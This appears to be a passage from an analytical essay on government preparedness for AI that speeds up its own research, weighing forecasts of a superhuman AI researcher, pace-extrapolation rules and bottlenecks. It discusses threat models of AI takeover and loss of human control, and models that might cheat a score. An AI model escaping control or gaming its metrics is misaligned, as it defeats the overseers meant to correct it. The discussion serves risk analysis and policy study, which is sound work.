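The Commerce Department's three-day order worked without any law written for frontier AI, but it still depended on preparation. The department could move so fast because export controls, though set up for other purposes, had already put in place the legal powers, the officials and the habit of compliance. The European Commission had legal powers designed for general-purpose AI, but after 18 weeks it had not opened a formal investigation. Having a law therefore doesn't guarantee a quick response. Officials also need to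 have agreed what evidence would make them act and what they would do first.

Letting governments act quickly is also dangerous, because an official who can stop a company's research in three days can do so for bad reasons, and the company may lose months of work before a court hears its case. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. The June order affected a single developer, while OpenAI received a request. There may have been good reasons for treating them differently, but officials can easily abuse a power that they can use against one company at a time.

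This seems to be a stronger reason to prepare carefully than not to prepare. In a real emergency, a government without a suitable measure would probably stretch whatever powers it had, with few limits on how it used them. A measure written beforehand could apply to every developer above the same threshold, expire after 60 days unless a legislature renewed it, and require officials to show their evidence to a judge. These limits would add some delay, though much less if the court and the officials had already agreed on a procedure. The remaining risk is that officials could misuse a standing power at any time, even when nobody needs it.

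Designing the right measure too early is also hard. In June, Amodei explained that safety advocates had mostly pushed for transparency rules, chip export controls and better data, partly because nobody knew what form AI's radical effects would take. The AI Act's first draft had the same problem with general-purpose models. Governments could reduce this problem by setting the procedure in law and leaving the numbers adjustable. For example, a law might require a waiting period before new models are used in the research, and let a regulator lengthen it from 14 days to 90 as the research speeds up.

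Some researchers doubt that any of this is necessary. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, thinks the big companies are "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train," as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. If Riedl is right, a measure that takes effect only when the evidence meets a set standard would do little harm, because it would never take effect. A false alarm would do more harm by holding up useful research, which is a reason to start with short, reversible steps such as a two-week pause.

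Governments could also measure their response time directly by running an unannounced drill with a developer and a data centre operator. Participants would receive a fictional report showing the pace passing 2×, and organisers would time how long they took to agree on an order and pause a test job. So far, governments can only guess their response time from other kinds of cases.

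## The case that only months or weeks would remain, and the case against

Within two weeks of METR's November estimate for Anthropic, several well-known researchers and commentators concluded that AI could surpass people at almost everything in about a year. A legislature that started work now would then finish too late. The argument has five premises:

1. Progress at a leading developer is about twice as fast as it used to be.
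2. AI causes most of that increase.
3. The effect compounds, because faster progress produces better AI, which speeds up research again.
4. No bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, stops the acceleration before it gets out of hand.
5. People start to respond late, so they can use only part of the time that remains.

The conclusion is less likely than any one of its premises. For example, if the first four premises are independent and each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 32%.

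### Who expects this, and how soon

Cotra published the argument on November 6, the day after METR's report. If today's researchers get a year's worth of work done in about a month, she expects that time to keep shrinking as AI improves, and she writes that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." She thinks it is reasonable to expect compounding by default, but she qualifies the one-year estimate by calling the extrapolation "naive." Cotra also calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

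The AI Futures Project followed on November 10. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, one a company would rather keep than its best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They reached their dates for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

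| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
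| Run the group's main model, keeping only runs with an AI-driven pace of 1.7× in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates span well over a year. The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The second could also be too early, because it uses the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported a 12× speed-up. The February date comes from a small part of the main model's range. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a pace of 1.7× or more by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive version. When the group also required an AI-driven pace of 1.2× in May, the date moved later.

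The best evidence that AI's help is growing fast may be the figures of 1.2× in May and 1.7× in November. But both are estimates, and the group was still working out why its model had been wrong.

Its claim that reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027* covers only the acceleration due to AI. Other measures have lagged behind the scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If AI is less capable than the scenario predicted but speeds up research more, either the scenario's estimate of how useful such AI would be is too low, or METR's estimate is too high.

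Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He also wants people to find out urgently whether AI that could overthrow a government is "three months or six months or 12 months" away (quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz, 2026). His forecast still implies that superintelligence is more likely than not to take longer than a year.

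Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He believes AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months.

Patel's main reason is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, whether or not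 those methods lead to deeper theory.

### How much one report should change a forecast

These forecasts share a lot of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest influence, and Cotra's essay is a commentary on it. If METR's estimate is too high, both forecasts are probably too early. Cotra also thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. Patel's forecast is more independent, since he cites METR but argues mostly from mathematics.

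The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed a lot within a year. In December 2025, its new model moved the automation of coding three to five years later. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly, and Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. It is reasonable to change a forecast after surprising evidence, but when a model gives an uncertain observation less than a 4% chance, the surprise should also reduce confidence in the observation. Keeping only the model runs that match 1.7× doesn't make that adjustment.

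Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with it and now thinks people are updating too quickly and in a "suspiciously asymmetric" way. Contrary evidence from the same month, such as OpenAI's survey of its researchers and Google DeepMind's return to the frontier, caused far less alarm.

The recent record of forecasting favours the people who are alarmed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and when they predicted something in six months, it would have been better to expect it in six to 18 months. The same rule would stretch the boldest forecasts for 2027 from one year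 to between one and three years, although it is based on ordinary progress and may not hold for runaway progress.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have made much of this update to their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already publishing.

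### What a doubling in one year would imply

The claim that about a year remains can be checked with the 1/m rule, under which the reciprocal of the pace falls in a straight line. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose from 1× in October 2025 to 2× in October 2026. The reciprocal fell from 1 to ½ in those twelve months, so it would reach zero in another twelve. The pace would pass 10× in about August 2027, 9.6 months after reaching 2×.

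If the pace rises from 1× to m in a year, the rule leaves 12 ÷ (m − 1) months. Small changes in m matter a great deal:

| Pace after one year | Where the figure comes from | Months until 10× | Months until the end time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9× | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2× | METR's overall judgment | 9.6 | 12 |
| 1.7× | The part due to AI | 14 | 17 |
| 1.4× | All developers' models included | 26 | 30 |
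| 1.1× | Lowest alternative analysis | 107 | 120 |

At 1.4×, the window is two and a half times as long as at 2×. AI's own contribution would also be about 1.4× if extra chips for experiments explain much of Anthropic's speed-up. Only the part of a speed-up due to AI can feed the loop, so 1.7× is a better starting point than 2×, even for someone who accepts all of METR's conclusions.

If the pace jumped once, to 2× in October 2025, and has stayed there, the reciprocal is no longer falling and the rule gives no end time. Anthropic would keep making two years of progress every year until something else changed. In dprkay's version, the pace jumped at Claude Mythos Preview and the slope afterward is 1.63 times the old one. The time remaining would then depend on whether that slope is still getting steeper, which a straight line through a few models can't show.

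METR's figure is an average over the year, which allows a much more alarming reading. If the pace started at 1×, followed the 1/m rule and averaged 1.9×, it would have reached 4.3× by October 2026, with less than four months left, and Anthropic's best models would have been gaining more than five index points a month. This seems unlikely, since 4.3× is well above the 3× at the top of METR's range, but one average can't rule it out. Estimates for each quarter would help far more than a more precise figure for the whole year.

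Using figures for AI's contribution at two dates avoids some of this trouble. If the contribution was 1.2× in May and 1.7× in November, the rule gives 12 months until 10× and 14 until the end time. That is close to Cotra's figure of a year, but a small error in either measurement would change the result by months. If the May figure had been 1.4×, the end time would be 28 months away.

The rule also describes a loop in which AI does all the research using a fixed supply of chips, but people still do much of the research at Anthropic. A given gain in AI should therefore speed up research by less than the rule assumes. But AI is still taking over tasks, which adds a temporary boost that the rule leaves out. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so "about a year" is an extrapolation rather than a measurement.

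### Whether one company's benchmarks show a real doubling

The doubling comes from one company's index, and mostly from tasks with clear answers. METR's figure, which includes other developers' models, is lower, at 1.4×. That would considerably weaken the first premise, unless competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

Supporters can point to other evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find from METR's own tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast. Patel cites OpenAI's figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. That is a striking change in how people work, but usage figures are weak evidence of what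 the researchers discovered.

AI performs less well on ordinary work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times those AI actually handles inside OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google. If this gap were constant, benchmarks could still measure the pace of progress correctly. Naam finds that it is widening, which would mean that progress on useful work is speeding up less than benchmark scores suggest. METR did not study either company, so his data don't directly contradict its estimate for Anthropic.

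The first premise seems likely in a weak form. Anthropic has probably sped up, and METR's staff saw more evidence than they could publish. It is much less certain whether the speedup is 1.4× or 2×, a difference that amounts to 18 months in the table.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the guess. Even if it is right, the acceleration may not continue.

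In Cotra's own derivation, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the pace at 2×. If that help stopped growing, Anthropic's pace would gradually fall. For the pace to rise, AI has to improve faster than the research gets harder. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, and published estimates of those returns lie on both sides of break-even.

The reply is that AI's help has been growing very quickly. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. This is good evidence that the pace could rise further in the next year. It is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does all the tasks, because the boost from taking over new ones then ends.

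A superhuman AI researcher could still arrive in 2027 without compounding. Lifland and colleagues' straight-line method, which includes no further acceleration, gives July or September because the recent pace is so high. Someone who thinks the rise was a single step therefore has little reason to rule out full automation within about a year, but good reason to doubt that progress would run away before then.

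### What might stand in the way

METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year. But a shortage of chips for experiments might not appear until researchers were several times faster, so its absence at a 2× speedup is only weak evidence that a 10× speedup is achievable.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, who disagree mainly about how likely a software-only explosion is. Erdil describes such an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of chips, and gives it a 10–20% chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

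In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which assumes that full automation has already happened, ten years of progress had a 12% chance of taking place within four months and an 18% chance within one year. Erdil, a sceptic, gives 10–20%, and that allows for the chance that full automation doesn't happen in time, so his estimate is, if anything, a little higher than theirs. Kokotajlo's is several times higher. He may have good reasons, since the simulation's inputs are rough and some evidence from 2026 favours faster progress. But his estimate depends on both early automation and unusually strong feedback, and METR's report is mainly evidence for early automation.

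Even so, Patel reports that the two agreed on more than he had expected. A 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 would justify serious preparation.

### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Tadepalli objects that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field as one more milestone in AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take decades dispute that step. They think AI will need data from other fields, which a faster research team can't simply produce. A superhuman researcher might know how to train an excellent AI lawyer or surgeon and still have to wait for examples of good legal work or surgery. Tadepalli finds this plausible but doesn't claim to have settled it.

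The objection applies to forecasts of superintelligence but has little force against an end point of 10×, because AI research could reach that pace while AI remained poor at surgery. People at the company might also lose track of the research long before AI mastered other professions. The end points used by Cotra, Christiano and Patel therefore depend on the extra premise that AI would progress from AI research to other skills, but concern about an uncontrollable pace of research does not.

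*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that better learning methods usually help with tasks beyond the ones they were developed for. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding problems and then became useful in many other areas. GPT-6 still can't do the work of Patel's video editor, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates those two models.

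Patel also tried to test the point about data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared model designs and public training datasets from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The main gains came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, and AI researchers can do both without being experts in law or medicine. This is a useful reply, but it covers text that already existed in large amounts, so it doesn't show how AI would learn skills that people rarely write down.

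Cindy Wu, responding to Patel, argued that before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures the real goal and that a model can't cheat. Wu thinks this is most of the work. Patel suggests measures that don't depend on any one training method, such as how quickly AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be good tests of general ability, but they may not measure the skills that Wu and Tadepalli have in mind, because much professional work, unlike a video game, has no score or known winner.

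Christiano argues that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre, without experience of every profession, could still have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. If so, the need for that experience might delay AI that can do every job without delaying the loss of control by as much. Past models give little evidence either way, since none has been far better than people at AI research while remaining weak at other work.

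### Whether people would respond too late

Christiano doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice when things start going wrong. The record so far partly supports him, since Anthropic's July models might have crossed an early-warning threshold and the public learned this only in November, from METR. Kinniment and colleagues also report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so the next evaluation may give a less clear result.

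Christiano also thinks that noticing an explosion would not be enough. A developer that built very powerful AI and held it back could still lose the model, or the methods behind it, to thieves, because security at the leading companies is too weak. It would have given up its lead without preventing anyone from using the technology. He therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their models and research secrets, instead of planning to slow down in the middle of an explosion.

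The public has nevertheless had a warning at a pace of about 2×, while people still do much of the research. In November, Anthropic delayed its next big training run and announced a two-week wait before new models join the research. Those steps are small, but Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so larger steps would push the forecast dates back. The forecasts could even turn out wrong because they persuaded people to act early.

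### Why weeks would take more than months

None of these forecasters expects AI progress to become too fast to control in the coming weeks. Christiano's shortest figure is three months, and Eth and Davidson conclude that full automation could produce dramatically more advanced AI "within months" on the same chips. A window of weeks requires one of two further conditions.

One is a large jump in the pace of progress at full automation. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, a pace that jumped to eight times its old level would take another three and a half weeks to pass 10×. But the jump would be smaller if AI took over the work gradually, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this has partly happened already. Long training runs would also hold back the pace, unless the company had already shortened them or found large improvements that don't require them.

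Warning time could also be short because the first sign comes late. In the example where the pace doubled in one year, someone who acts when the pace reaches 2× has 9.6 months before it reaches 10×. Someone who waits until 4× has 3.6 months, and someone who waits until 8× has only 18 days, which is less time than OpenAI needed to strengthen its protections for Astra. The acceleration is the same in all three cases. A government that insisted on unmistakable proof could therefore have weeks to act instead of months, even without a jump.
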